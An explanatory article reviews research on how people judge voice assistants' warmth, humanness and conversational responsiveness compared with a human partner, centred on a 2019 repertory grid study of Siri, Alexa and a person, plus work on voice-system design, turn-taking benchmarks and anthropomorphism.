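# How people judge the warmth, humanness and responsiveness of voice assistants against a human conversation partner

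## Voice assistants and the ways they are compared with people

A voice assistant is software that people speak to and that answers in speech, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Because people talk with it, they tend to compare it with a human conversation partner, and on most social points it does badly. In *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction*, Doyle, Edwards and colleagues (2019) had 21 participants ask Siri, Alexa and a member of the research team the same nine questions and then describe how the three differed. One participant found the assistants "quite disengaged compared to the human", another thought they said things "really coldly", and participants generally found their language formal. When asked "How are you today?", the human partner answered and returned the question. Siri and Alexa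 did not, and another participant described them as "just an answer, and end of conversation".

These are separate complaints about the voice, the choice of words and conversations that stop. They may have different causes, and a technical change that fixes one may not affect the others. Much of the technology has changed since 2019.

### Two generations of assistant

The versions of Siri and Alexa that Doyle and colleagues' participants used were command-based assistants, which matched requests to a fixed set of functions and scripted replies. Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, describe how such software looks for keywords or phrases to identify what the user wants. It mostly handles one request at a time ("Set the alarm", "Who invented the light bulb?") and often loses the context of earlier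 ones, so the participant who complained of "end of conversation" seems to have described the design accurately. People therefore kept to tasks such as setting alarms, sending messages and checking the weather.

Newer voice assistants replace the list of functions with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. Mahmood and colleagues built an early version by connecting ChatGPT to an Alexa device. Twenty people used it to diagnose an ailment, plan a trip and argue with an opinionated AI. The language model handled most of the errors that would have stopped an older assistant from recognising what the user wanted, and it could follow a conversation over several exchanges. But ChatGPT was slow to reply, and Alexa would time out while waiting, so the researchers had to program fillers and small talk to cover the gaps.

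### Turns, backchannels and prosody

A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before the other speaks. Turns do not have clear boundaries, because people pause mid-sentence and listeners make small noises while someone else is talking. A short noise that shows attention without taking the turn, such as "uh huh" or "mm hmm", is called a backchannel.

Engineers need numerical thresholds to test how software handles acknowledgements, pauses and changes of speaker. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for real-time voice systems, counts a system as backchannelling properly if it gives at least one short acknowledgement during a long user turn and never speaks for more than three seconds or ten words at a stretch. The pause test splits a sentence in two with 1.5 seconds of silence, and the system fails if it makes any sound during that silence. In an ordinary change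 of speaker, the system must start its reply no earlier than 50 milliseconds before the end of the user's last word and no later than 2.5 seconds after it. These thresholds are conventions, and the upper limit for replies is rather generous, but they show that a system can fail by speaking too early as well as too late.

Prosody is the pitch, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech. It can make "that's great" sound sincere or sarcastic. A written transcript leaves out nearly all of it.

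### What happens to a spoken request

Suppose that someone says "Everything is fine" in an unsteady voice, stops for a second, and then starts to add something.

In a command-based assistant, a speech recogniser converts the sound into words, and another program searches them for a phrase that matches one of the assistant's functions. If it finds one, the assistant carries out the function and a speech synthesiser reads out a scripted reply. If a user says "Everything is fine" in an unsteady voice, the recogniser passes on the words but not the unsteadiness. The program will probably find no match for the words either, unless a scriptwriter foresaw them, because they are not a request. Mahmood and colleagues list speech that the software recognises but cannot handle as a standard error of voice assistants, along with speech that it misses, fails to recognise or gets wrong.

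A cascade keeps the speech recognition and speech synthesis of the earlier design but puts a language model between them. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The language model can interpret a remark such as "Everything is fine" and whatever follows it. However, only text passes between the parts, so emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, presents this limit as the starting point for more integrated designs.

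The cascade also loses timing. Before the language model can start, software has to determine that the speaker has finished, usually by waiting for a set length of silence, so the one-second pause in our example may well end the turn. The three models then run one after another, and each adds delay. He and colleagues tested a cascade alongside six systems that can listen and speak at once. The cascade scored highest of the seven on spoken tasks, with 38 out of 50, but second-worst on timing. Because its language model handled the tasks well, they could trace the timing failures to the step that detects the end of a turn.

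Some voice assistants use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound, so the model receives the unsteadiness in a speaker's voice. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was of this type, but deciding when the user had finished speaking was still a separate step. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that OpenAI's earlier systems used a small "turn detector", which cut the user off if it guessed too soon and delayed the reply if it guessed too late. The large model could begin only after that guess. In GPT Realtime, OpenAI's service for developers, the default setting ends the user's turn after 500 milliseconds of silence, according to *People Making Conversation* (2026), an evaluation of how naturally speech models converse. A speaker who pauses for longer than that in the middle of a sentence would therefore lose the turn.

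Full-duplex systems, which listen and speak at the same time, do not use the separate detector. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, processes incoming sound continuously, even while it speaks. The model selects many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call another program. It can therefore produce a "mhmm" in the middle of a user's turn, which a strictly turn-based system cannot do. Some delay remains, and He et al. put the lag between GPT-Live's server and the user's end at about 1.5 seconds in their set-up.

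Tone may also be lost when GPT-Live hands harder questions to a text-and-reasoning model in the background. Uberti and Malkani describe how a server uses partial transcripts to divide the continuous talk into separate messages for the parts of ChatGPT that still need them. If the background model gets its task in that form, it doesn't receive the speaker's tone, just as the language model in a cascade doesn't.

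### Sound that arrives but makes no difference

A voice assistant can receive a speaker's tone of voice without acting on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems that take in and return audio (GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models). In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and the caller insisted, while crying, that nothing was wrong. All four systems closed the call as routine in all five runs, as they did with a calm caller. When asked directly whether the speaker in a recording sounded distressed, however, three of the four reliably told the crying version from the calm one. When instructed to attend to the caller's voice, the systems mentioned the distress more often but still closed the call.

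The callers in that experiment were synthetic voices, though human listeners recognised the intended emotion in every emotional clip. Each condition was run only five times, and the tests predate GPT-Live. Still, the pattern was very consistent across three companies' products. The results place the loss somewhere between registering a tone and acting on it, which no diagram of the components would show.

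Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a way to say precisely when a transcript is enough. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I(A; Y) measures how much the audio tells one about the answer, and I(T; Y) how much the transcript does. For a question of fact the surplus is close to zero, and a model with access to the sound should behave just like a cascade built on the same language model. For sarcasm or distress the surplus ought to be large, and a model that works on audio ought to pull ahead.

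On the whole, processing audio directly did not make models respond to how a speaker sounded. Billa compared speech models, which take in audio, with cascades, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. Three of the comparisons used the same language model in both systems. In one of these, which involved sorting news stories by topic, the speech model Ultravox gave the same wrong answer as its matched cascade in 96 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. On recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, three openly available speech models scored between 30 and 44 per cent, while the strongest cascade, which had only the words, scored 52. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than that cascade on emotion but beat it on sarcasm, 68 per cent to 60. These models replied in text and are no longer recent, so the figures do not carry over directly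 to current voice products, but they undermine the assumption that an assistant that processes audio also responds to how the user sounds.

### Voice products in late 2026

ChatGPT Voice now runs on GPT-Live. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, including people who only dictate. On November 19, 2026, OpenAI opened a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to outside developers, who can build it into websites, apps and customer service, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Google also has a live voice service, Gemini Live.

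Siri AI and Alexa+ have succeeded the two assistants from the 2019 study. Apple released Siri AI to the public with the iPhone software iOS 27 on September 14, and used Google's Gemini models in training it (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). On devices that can run Apple's most advanced on-device model, users can adjust how expressive Siri's voice is and how fast it speaks (Apple, 2026). Amazon advertises Alexa+ as capable of "free-flowing conversations" after the user says "Alexa" once, and as offering a choice of personality styles. This advertising is not evidence of how people judge the assistant, but it does show that the makers see the old complaints about coldness and dead-end answers as problems to fix.

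### Three kinds of comparison

Claims that assistants seem less warm or less human than people rest on quite different sorts of evidence, and it matters which.

Researchers can have the same people talk to both a voice assistant and a person, as Doyle and colleagues did in one sitting and in random order. Everyone then reacts to real exchanges covering the same questions, so a difference in topic cannot explain why the human seemed warmer. However, participants knew which partner was the person, so the design cannot separate coldness in the assistant's voice from coldness that people expect of machines. Doyle and colleagues note that the human partner was highly salient, which may have made some differences more prominent, and that using nine set questions limited the sort of dialogue participants could reflect on. Participants asked the questions and their partners answered, which is closer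 to an interview than to a chat. Thirteen of the 21 participants had used voice assistants rarely or never, so for most of them the study captured something near a first impression, and a single session cannot show how that impression might fade or strengthen.

Interviewers can instead ask people to compare from memory. Mahmood and colleagues cite such work by Clark and others (2019) for the finding that users regard their exchanges with assistants as transactional, a way to get a particular task done, rather than as conversation. Unlike a laboratory session, interviews can cover months of use at home and what people want from talk in general. But nobody has a record of the exchanges that people are recalling. Someone may be comparing talks with an old friend to asking an assistant to set a kitchen timer, and then the answer reflects the relationship and the task at least as much as the way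 the assistant speaks. Recollections also go out of date as the product changes. People can draw on memory in laboratory sessions too. One of Doyle and colleagues' participants illustrated a point with Google Assistant, which was not part of the experiment.

Listeners can also judge recordings of other people's conversations. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements from 397 people, who heard short dialogues and decided whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. The machines were nine speech-to-speech systems, which take in speech and reply in speech over several turns. Because listeners are not told the answer beforehand, they have to base their judgement on the recording. The method also allows researchers to test many systems with many judges. However, the results depend on who is listening, as those most familiar with AI were right 79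 per cent of the time and those least familiar 64 per cent.

Preparing such recordings removes much of what a user would experience. The dialogues with machines typically ran for 20 to 60 seconds. Li and colleagues evened out the silences between speakers, discarded many of the human dialogues that contained interruptions, and removed dialogues in which a system disclosed that it was a machine. In some dialogues, they had told the system to play a human role, such as the speaker's mother. The experiment therefore cannot test timing, and it concerns assistants instructed to pass for people, which most assistants do not ordinarily do. Listeners are also never the ones being answered, so they can tell from a recording that a voice sounds human without learning how it feels to talk to a voice that seems interested in them, or one that does not.

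Much of the evidence that companies publish includes no human conversation partner. OpenAI, for example, had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and the older Advanced Voice Mode. Participants strongly preferred GPT-Live, including for its turn-taking and how natural it felt, but this result doesn't show how closely either product resembles a person.

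## What people said after talking to a person, Alexa and Siri

The complaints that assistants were disengaged, cold and formal came from a structured interview, and its structure affects how much we can conclude from them. Doyle and colleagues wanted to find out what people have in mind when they judge how humanlike a voice assistant is. Earlier research on humanness had mostly dealt with robots and on-screen characters, which people can judge by their faces, bodies and movements. A smart speaker has little more than a case and a light, so the researchers had participants supply the terms of the comparison themselves.

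### The sessions

Doyle and colleagues recruited 24 people at a European university by email and posters, and paid each €10. They excluded three from the analysis who could not complete the interview task without help. The remaining 21 had an average age of 23 and were native or near-native English speakers. Only five used voice assistants at least a few times a week, and another three used them a few times a month.

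Siri ran on an iPhone and Alexa on an Echo Dot (a small smart speaker with a ring of coloured light). The nine questions came in three groups:

- **Conversational:** "How are you today?", "Where are you from?" and "Tell me a joke".
- **Factual:** who a certain famous person is, the square root of a three-digit number, and the way to the city centre.
- **Opinion:** whether the partner liked the participant's favourite kind of music, where to eat the participant's favourite food, and what the partner thought of the famous person from the factual group.

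The answers were unscripted, but the lead researcher kept introductions to a minimum so that participants and the human partner would not drift into other subjects.

The researchers chose these questions to bring out differences between people and assistants. For example, "Where are you from?" is a normal question for a person but odd for a smart speaker. Such questions are a sensible way to collect many differences in a short session, but the results cannot show how often these differences bother people in daily use, when they mostly want a timer or the weather.

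### The repertory grid

After the conversations, participants were interviewed using a method based on the repertory grid technique. The technique derives from psychologist George Kelly's 1955 theory that people make sense of the world through their own contrasts, such as tall–short or tense–relaxed. The things being compared are called "elements" and each contrast is called a "construct". The interviewer presents three elements and asks the participant to name a quality that sets one apart from the other two. The participant then names the opposite of that quality and rates each element on a scale between the two words.

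*Capturing User Experiences of Mobile Information Technology with the Repertory Grid Technique* (Fallman and Waterworth, 2010) reports a study in which 18 people saw seven mobile devices, three at a time. In a typical case, one participant compared a digital camera, a mobile phone and a prototype for scrolling web pages, and called the camera "warm" and the other two "cold". The participant then rated all seven devices from 1 (warm) to 7 (cold). But when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings, the camera was one of the colder devices. A construct such as warm/cold is specific to the person who came up with it, and the word "warm" alone could refer to a temperature or a feeling.

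Doyle and colleagues had only three elements, so every participant compared the same three partners throughout. They also had participants write down a list of words before turning to the opposites. *What Do We See in Them?* (Doyle, Clark and Cowan, 2021), a later paper based on the same sessions, reports that participants were told to list words for the key similarities and differences between the partners, "focusing on their communicative abilities". If someone got stuck, the interviewer suggested thinking about how they had felt about the way each partner received and communicated information, but did not suggest any words.

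In an invented example that follows the study's steps, a participant writes "formal". The interviewer asks for an opposite that fits what the participant meant, even if it isn't the dictionary one, and the participant chooses "colloquial". If someone else chose "friendly", "formal" would describe an attitude rather than a choice of words. The participant then marks where each partner belongs on a 134-millimetre line with the two words at either end. The human goes 15 millimetres from the "colloquial" end, Alexa 90 and Siri 115. These marks show that the participant found both assistants more formal than the human, and Alexa somewhat less formal than Siri. In the study, participants also talked aloud while choosing their words, so most words came with an explanation.

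Doyle and colleagues used the marks to interpret the word pairs and reported no average distances, so their study can show that people put the assistants towards the formal end of the line, but not how far along it.

Doyle and colleagues call the first word of a pair "implicit" and its opposite "emergent". Other researchers use the terms the other way round, as in *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition*, a repertory grid study of mothers.

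### Eight themes

The participants produced 266 word pairs, or nearly 13 each, and 246 of the pairs were unique. Three of the researchers first labelled every pair independently. Two of them and two speech researchers who had not yet worked on the data then compared the pairs with one another and settled on the themes. Two coders then independently sorted all the pairs into those themes.

| Theme | Word pairs | Share of all pairs | Example (human / assistant) | Agreement between coders |
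|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's knowledge | 72 | 27.1% | opinionated / non-judgmental | 95.8% |
| Interpersonal connection | 48 | 18.1% | engaged / remote | 83.3% |
| Linguistic content | 41 | 15.4% | colloquial / formal | 51.2% |
| Performance and capabilities | 27 | 10.2% | hesitating / confident, decisive | 63.0% |
| Conversational interactivity | 24 | 9.0% | two-way / one-way | 87.5% |
| Partner's identity and role | 21 | 7.9% | to help / to serve | 100% |
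| Vocal qualities | 17 | 6.4% | enthusiasm / monotonous | 64.7% |
| Behavioural affordances (allowances people make for a partner) | 13 | 4.9% | natural / conscious | 84.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 1.1% | fair / unreasonable | 100% |

The 21 pairs listed for performance and capabilities in the published table are a misprint for 27. The paper's text has 27, and only that number brings the total to 266 and matches the printed share of 10.2 per cent.

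The counts show how many contrasts people came up with, not how much each theme mattered to them. One talkative participant could contribute several pairs to the same theme. Six of the nine questions asked for a fact or an opinion, so it is not surprising that knowledge has the highest count. The voice may matter more than its 17 pairs suggest, because a listener who hears a flat voice may write down "disinterested" or "cold", and words of that kind were counted under interpersonal connection.

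The agreement between the two coders gives some idea of how firm the boundaries are. Doyle and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. This statistic corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The percentages in the table work out at 214 agreements in 266 pairs, or about 80 per cent. With themes of these sizes, chance alone would produce about 16 per cent, and (0.80 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) is indeed about 0.76.

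Overall agreement was good, but it was weak for linguistic content. The coders agreed on only 21 of the 41 pairs in that category, compared with every pair about identity and role and nearly every pair about knowledge. They settled their differences by discussion, and the lead author made the final assignments. The disagreement suggests that remarks about wording are hard to separate from remarks about warmth or interactivity, and that the figure of 41 is not reliable. It does not cast doubt on the finding that participants called the assistants formal.

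### Disengaged, fake and hard to relate to

The participant who found the assistants "quite disengaged" was referring mainly to their answers to personal questions, such as where they were from and how they were. The same participant said Alexa tended to "churn out answers", which made it less relatable. Relatability is the impression that a conversation partner has experiences or attitudes one could share. A fluent reply to "How are you today?" doesn't create that impression if the listener thinks the assistant hasn't experienced a day. Another participant mentioned a "lack of feeling and lack of humor", and a third called the assistants "disinterested".

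Participants disliked much of the assistants' existing sociability. Two described the interaction as "fake" and "completely false", and jokes and other attempts to be relatable sometimes strengthened that feeling. Participants found these attempts dry and unfunny, or saw them as simulating a social connection. When the assistants conveyed emotion, one participant felt that "they were only pretending". Another wanted them to be more humanlike but reported feeling "deep in the uncanny valley", the unease that people feel at something almost but not quite human.

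Designers would find it hard to act on the complaint that an assistant is "disengaged", because the users who made it may call the assistant fake if it starts adding friendly remarks. Some participants described the person, Alexa and Siri as friendly but still found the assistants harder to relate to, so friendliness was not quite what separated them.

One participant felt "at the same level" as the human but saw the exchange with the assistants as dictating for an answer, "a master-slave type thing". Another was conscious that the assistant was a product sold by a company. Commercial motives could well make friendly talk seem less sincere. However, a third participant thought an assistant's purpose was "transparent" compared with that of a person, whose reasons for talking may be complicated. These two views are compatible, because someone can know exactly what a product is for and still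 be wary of the company that sells it.

### Facts, opinions and a favourite band

When participants compared what people and assistants know, they often contrasted experience with facts. They thought the assistants had access to more information than a person but could do less with it. They described the assistants as "literal" and "very bookish", and said the assistants seemed to "just pull up a Wikipedia page". A person asked about David Bowie could "talk for like ten minutes".

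One participant was more specific about what the assistants lacked. When asked about the actor Chuck Norris, the human partner had said he was very conservative, which brought politics into the answer. The participant thought the assistants might be able to say that Norris liked pizza, but could not infer that he also liked cheese and tomatoes. That complaint is now out of date, since language models make such inferences easily. The contrast between fact and experience has held up better, because a person can recommend a restaurant after enjoying a meal there, whereas an assistant has only what other people have written about it.

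Alexa sometimes stated a preference. One participant remembered it saying that it liked Queen and, they thought, "Bohemian Rhapsody", and said this "felt very human-like". Another felt "manipulated" when Alexa named a favourite band and song. A third heard it refer to the television series *The X-Files* and immediately imagined "whatever Silicon Valley guy on his lunch break" had added the line. This participant felt it was "almost trying too hard", which spoiled the effect for them.

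The guess about where the line came from was close to the truth. In its report on a talk by Miriam Daniel, then an Amazon vice-president, VentureBeat (2018) explained that a team at the company decided what Alexa said about itself. The team gave it a favourite colour (ultraviolet) and a favourite American football team (the Seattle Seahawks) to make it seem more human. The preferences varied by country. Daniel said that Alexa could not like the same beer in Germany as in the United States, and that a question about film stars in India required a Bollywood answer.

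When a person says they like Queen, the listener learns something about them and can ask why. Alexa's answer mainly reflected a decision about what would please customers in a given country. "Manipulated" is a strong word for a remark about a rock song, but the participant had noticed a real difference between Alexa's answer and a person's.

Apple took a different approach with Siri. In June 2018 its internal guidelines included the sentence "In nearly all cases, Siri doesn't have a point of view", according to Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019). Those guidelines were mainly about sensitive subjects, so they may have had little to do with Siri's answers about music. Neither approach would have satisfied everyone in the study, because participants counted the absence of opinions as a difference from human conversation, and several distrusted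 opinions when they got them.

### What "formal" meant

Participants used "formal" and related words for several features of the assistants' language. One said they were "always using full sentences", and others called them "polite", "diplomatic" or "safe". The human partner tended to answer with a narrative, while the assistants gave descriptions. Some participants found Alexa less formal than Siri because of its humour. But participants often found small talk from an assistant excessive or out of place, and one called it "a bit weird".

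The word pairs under this theme are inconsistent. In one, the human gives short answers and the assistant long ones, while in another the human is "expansive" and the assistant "to-the-point". Participants described the assistants as polite, yet one pair contrasts a polite human with a blunt or rude assistant. This is probably partly because the two assistants behaved differently, since participants often criticised Alexa for giving too much information and found Siri more concise. The type of question must have mattered too, because a square root takes only a few words and a biography can take many more. Given these inconsistencies, nobody could turn "too formal" into a single instruction, such as to use shorter sentences.

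Participants also disagreed about tone of voice. The participant who said that the assistants spoke "really coldly" missed the "ups and downs" of a human voice. Another thought that all the voices were "relatively cheery" but that the human was "much more emotionally cheery".

A third participant complained that one of the assistants paused while telling a joke, "but that's not natural". The pause may have been deliberate. Amazon's account of how its staff write jokes for Alexa describes weekly sessions where the writers first hear each new joke in Alexa's voice, then add a pause or change a word. They relied on puns and other wordplay because the voice had a limited range of intonation. The account is more recent than the study, and the joke may have been Siri's, so the connection is only possible. But a deliberate pause in a voice like that would explain the reaction. A comedian's pause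 works partly because the voice before it signals that something is coming, and without that signal the listener just hears a gap.

### Answers that began or ended a conversation

Participants singled out two of the human partner's replies as conversational. The human would ask "How are you?" in return, and when a participant asked about rock music, the human said that it depended on what one meant by it. This participant said of the second reply, "that's the beginning of a conversation, it's not just an answer".

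The reply did not reveal whether the human liked rock music, but it gave the participant something to respond to. With the assistants, "once they give an answer, that's it", and to get more the user had to "ask them another question". One participant described these exchanges as "very little conversation and more, like, commands".

The set questions must have contributed to this impression, since participants had to move on to the next one whatever the partner replied. They couldn't find out how long a conversation with the human would have lasted, or whether Alexa could have answered a follow-up about Queen. They were comparing how much room each reply left for further conversation, and the replies were enough to show a clear difference.

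The participants' own way of speaking may also have caused some of the dead ends, because even a capable partner has little to build on when someone speaks in careful commands. Many of the contrasts about making allowances concerned how people adapted to the assistants. One participant tried to pronounce words more accurately, another knew how to get the right information by phrasing questions in a way nobody would in conversation, and a third "didn't know the rules". With the human, people felt they could be more informal and spontaneous. Some also suggested that they would be more patient with a person's limitations than with a machine's. The study has no recordings of people speaking more freely to the assistants, so it can't show whether their way of speaking made a difference.

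Amazon has since made some of these qualities adjustable. In February 2026 it added three personality styles to Alexa+, called Brief, Chill and Sweet (Android Authority, 2026). Amazon builds them on five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. These closely match the 2019 complaints, except that none covers taking the conversation further. Engadget's *Amazon introduces three personality styles for Alexa+* quotes sample replies to "Alexa, how's it going?" The Chill voice answers that life is treating it well, and the Sweet voice that it is "radiating pure joy". Neither asks the user anything in return. Two advertising samples reveal little about how Alexa+ handles a longer exchange, but they show that a warmer tone doesn't by itself give the user more to respond to.

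### Where the assistants did better

The harshest critics also said good things about the assistants. The participant who called the interaction "completely false" and felt manipulated by Alexa's taste in music preferred the assistants' directions for getting to the city centre. The human's directions would have left this participant not knowing which bus to take. The participant who found the assistants disengaged believed that computers "don't make errors" and noticed that they replied without the "umm" of a person stopping to think.

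Many others remarked on the speed of the replies. These are impressions, because the researchers did not time the replies or check their accuracy. The belief that computers make no errors overestimates them. These command-based assistants also had a speed advantage that Mahmood and colleagues' later combination of ChatGPT and Alexa lacked.

Participants had no trouble understanding the speech. One described the assistants' pronunciation as "very sharp", and another said they could understand all three partners. People could evidently find a voice both clear and cold, so clearer speech would not have resolved their complaint about coldness.

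Participants grouped Siri with the human, and apart from Alexa, in how it confirmed that it had understood them. The phone's screen showed the words Siri had recognised, and some participants thought Siri confirmed its understanding better than Alexa or the human did. They compared the screen with a person's facial expressions and gestures. Alexa relied on speech and a coloured light, and speech alone could leave people unsure whether their partner had understood.

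For these participants, "more human" therefore meant something different from "better". The human partner typically hesitated and gave vague directions, and no participant asked for an assistant that did more of either.

### How the design shaped the answers

A repertory grid produces comparisons, so its results depend on what the researcher includes in the set. Fallman and Waterworth stress that they are never absolute. Every comparison here involved two assistants and one person, so the easiest contrast to draw was always between machine and human. If the person had been a call-centre worker reading from a script, words such as "formal" and "disinterested" might have fitted the human as well. If Google Assistant had taken the person's place, participants would presumably have written more about the differences between products. Doyle and colleagues suggest that later studies should include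 more partners.

The human partner was also physically present and could use her face and hands. At least one participant mentioned that she could give "a physical representation as an answer". Some of the warmth and engagement that participants noticed may therefore have come from her body language rather than her speech. A telephone conversation with her would have been a closer match for Alexa. She also seems to have been rather good company, since she questioned what rock music was and brought up Chuck Norris's politics. A shy or hurried partner would have set a lower standard, and because the comparison included only one person, there is no way to tell which of her behaviours are typical of people in general.

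The sample leaves out most of the people who use voice assistants. The participants were volunteers who answered an email or a poster at one university, although the paper refers to "random sampling". Removing the three who could not complete the grid favoured people who find it easy to put impressions into words. A 75-year-old, or someone who relies on an assistant because they cannot see a screen, might care less about jokes and more about whether the assistant recognises their speech correctly.

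The remarks themselves are still credible, because the participants had just heard the replies they were describing and chose the words themselves. The eight themes are a useful list of what people may mean when they say that an assistant is unlike a person, but they do not show how those things are connected. Sorting word pairs by meaning cannot establish, for example, whether someone who finds an assistant cold also finds it fake. That requires a large number of people to rate assistants on the same pairs, and Doyle and colleagues later developed a questionnaire for this purpose.

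## Anthropomorphism: treating a voice as a person and judging it to be like one

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human, but people often use the word more loosely, for at least three things. Someone may respond to a voice out of social habit, as when they say "please" without thinking. They may believe that the voice belongs to something with a mind, which could be pleased or hurt. Or they may judge how closely it resembles a human conversation partner. Because these reactions are different, it is not inconsistent to thank Alexa for reading out a shopping list and also describe it as a machine, as some people do.

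People can treat a voice as a person without judging it to be like one. Someone can say "good night" to a speaker every evening, be quite sure that it feels nothing, and rate it as thoroughly machine-like. The complaints about coldness and formality in the 2019 interviews were judgements of how closely the voice resembled a person. Much of the older research on how people treat machines is about habit, and it doesn't directly show whether anyone finds a machine warm.

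### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues claimed that "computers are social actors". They argued that people apply to computers the social rules they have learned with other people, even when they know that a computer is not a person.

Their best-known experiment relied on a rule of politeness. A student who thinks a lesson was mediocre will probably be kinder about it to the teacher than to someone else. In the experiment, a talking computer tutored and tested participants, all of them expert computer users, then assessed their performance and its own, which it rated favourably. Participants then answered the same 21 questions about how well the computer had done, a third of them on that computer, a third on a different computer across the room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it significantly higher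 than the others did.

All participants had the same session and answered the same questions in the same order, so the difference must have come from where they answered. They firmly denied having been polite to a computer when the researchers suggested it. The pattern also appeared in a follow-up with a computer that used only text, so this kind of politeness does not require a voice. But a voice can also prompt people to apply gender stereotypes. In a 1997 experiment, people rated tutoring computers with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and those with a male voice as better on technical subjects.

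Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of such experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. They argued that a few cues, such as words or a role that a person would normally fill, trigger a well-practised routine, and people stop attending to the signs that they are not dealing with a person. They rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation. If they are right, politeness to a machine is not evidence of a belief that it has a mind. The participants' denials do not prove that they lacked this belief, because people may be unwilling to admit to a belief that sounds foolish, but expert users are unlikely to have thought that a 1990s desktop computer had feelings.

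Later work has cast doubt on how generally the claim, usually abbreviated to CASA, holds. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, revisited the early experiments about thirty years later and found that people no longer showed the same social behaviour. According to *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. Familiarity may explain some of this, since people who grew up with computers have had time to develop separate habits for them, but it does not obviously explain why the effect was clearest in people in their forties.

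A voice assistant's speech may still trigger habits that a desktop computer's screen no longer does. But a response that fades within a generation is not automatic and universal in the way the original claim seemed to describe.

Even when habit does operate, it has limits. In a text-based experiment, every participant received scripted replies from a computer, but the researchers told some of them that a person in the next room was typing. Those participants did many more of the things people do to establish a relationship. Belief about the partner evidently affects that kind of talk, whether or not it affects the use of "please" and "thank you".

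### What "she" means

Personification means treating or describing a thing as a person, and researchers have often measured it by counting pronouns. An owner counts as personifying Alexa if they call it "she" rather than "it". Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, give good reasons to distrust this measure.

Researchers put Echo Dot speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and all used computers, phones or tablets less than once a day. The researchers interviewed each person four times, collected daily diary entries by automated phone call, and kept logs of what people said to Alexa. All seven called Alexa "she" or "her" at some point. One woman used the pronoun to avoid waking the device, explaining to a visitor that "if I say her name she is gonna come on". Another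 participant said "she worked fine" about a device that had earlier stopped responding, much as someone might speak of a boat. The woman who avoided the name also used "it" when describing how Alexa made her laugh in the morning.

Younger and more technical users were no more consistent. *Investigating user perceptions of commercial virtual assistants* (2022) reports on interviews with 26 students at the Illinois Institute of Technology between November 2019 and March 2020. Nine of them used gendered pronouns for an assistant, 56 times in all. One noticed this mid-sentence: "see I even said she like she's a person". Another personified Siri by saying "she is responsive to my commands" but, a moment later, doubted whether "she" could respond properly to feelings.

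Pronouns are therefore weak evidence of what people believe about a voice assistant. They may be slightly better evidence of friendliness, but many English speakers would call an assistant with a female voice and a woman's name "she" in any case.

### Who personifies an assistant most

Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Purington and others and by Lopatovska and Williams, in which personification was more common in households with several people. Purington and others, who analysed online reviews, also linked it to more sociable exchanges with the device. Both studies relied heavily on names and pronouns, however, so some of the household effect may arise because people who live with others have more occasions to talk about the speaker as well as to it.

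Pradhan and colleagues found a different influence, the lack of conversation at home. Six of their seven participants lived alone, and several described Alexa as company when they talked about this. One, who had been married for a long time, said "It was kinda nice having somebody say goodnight to me". She spent her evenings with a group in the lobby of her building, where they all said goodnight to one another, but nobody was there when she went to bed. Another participant, who missed her family "terribly", pictured a relative's face to go with the voice.

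These accounts fit part of a theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about human beings comes readily to mind, when they want to understand or predict something, and when they want company. Pradhan and colleagues saw signs that readily available knowledge about people and the wish for company played a part, but no clear evidence that the wish to predict did. Seven people are too few to establish how common any of this is.

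In *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 voice assistant owners in the United Kingdom and based their main analysis on the 328 who had Alexa. Respondents rated how well 30 traits described Alexa. Twenty were human traits, such as "curious", "friendly" and "humble", and ten were machine traits, such as "artificial" and "mechanical". Respondents also answered 15 questions about trust and 15 about closeness, adapted from a model of how human relationships develop.

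People who attributed more human traits to Alexa tended to feel closer to it (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and to trust it more (0.31). Closeness and trust were more strongly correlated, at 0.58. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether trust leads people to see Alexa as more human or the reverse. Seymour and Van Kleek suggest that anthropomorphism, closeness and trust may share a common cause. Trust in Amazon also correlated with all three.

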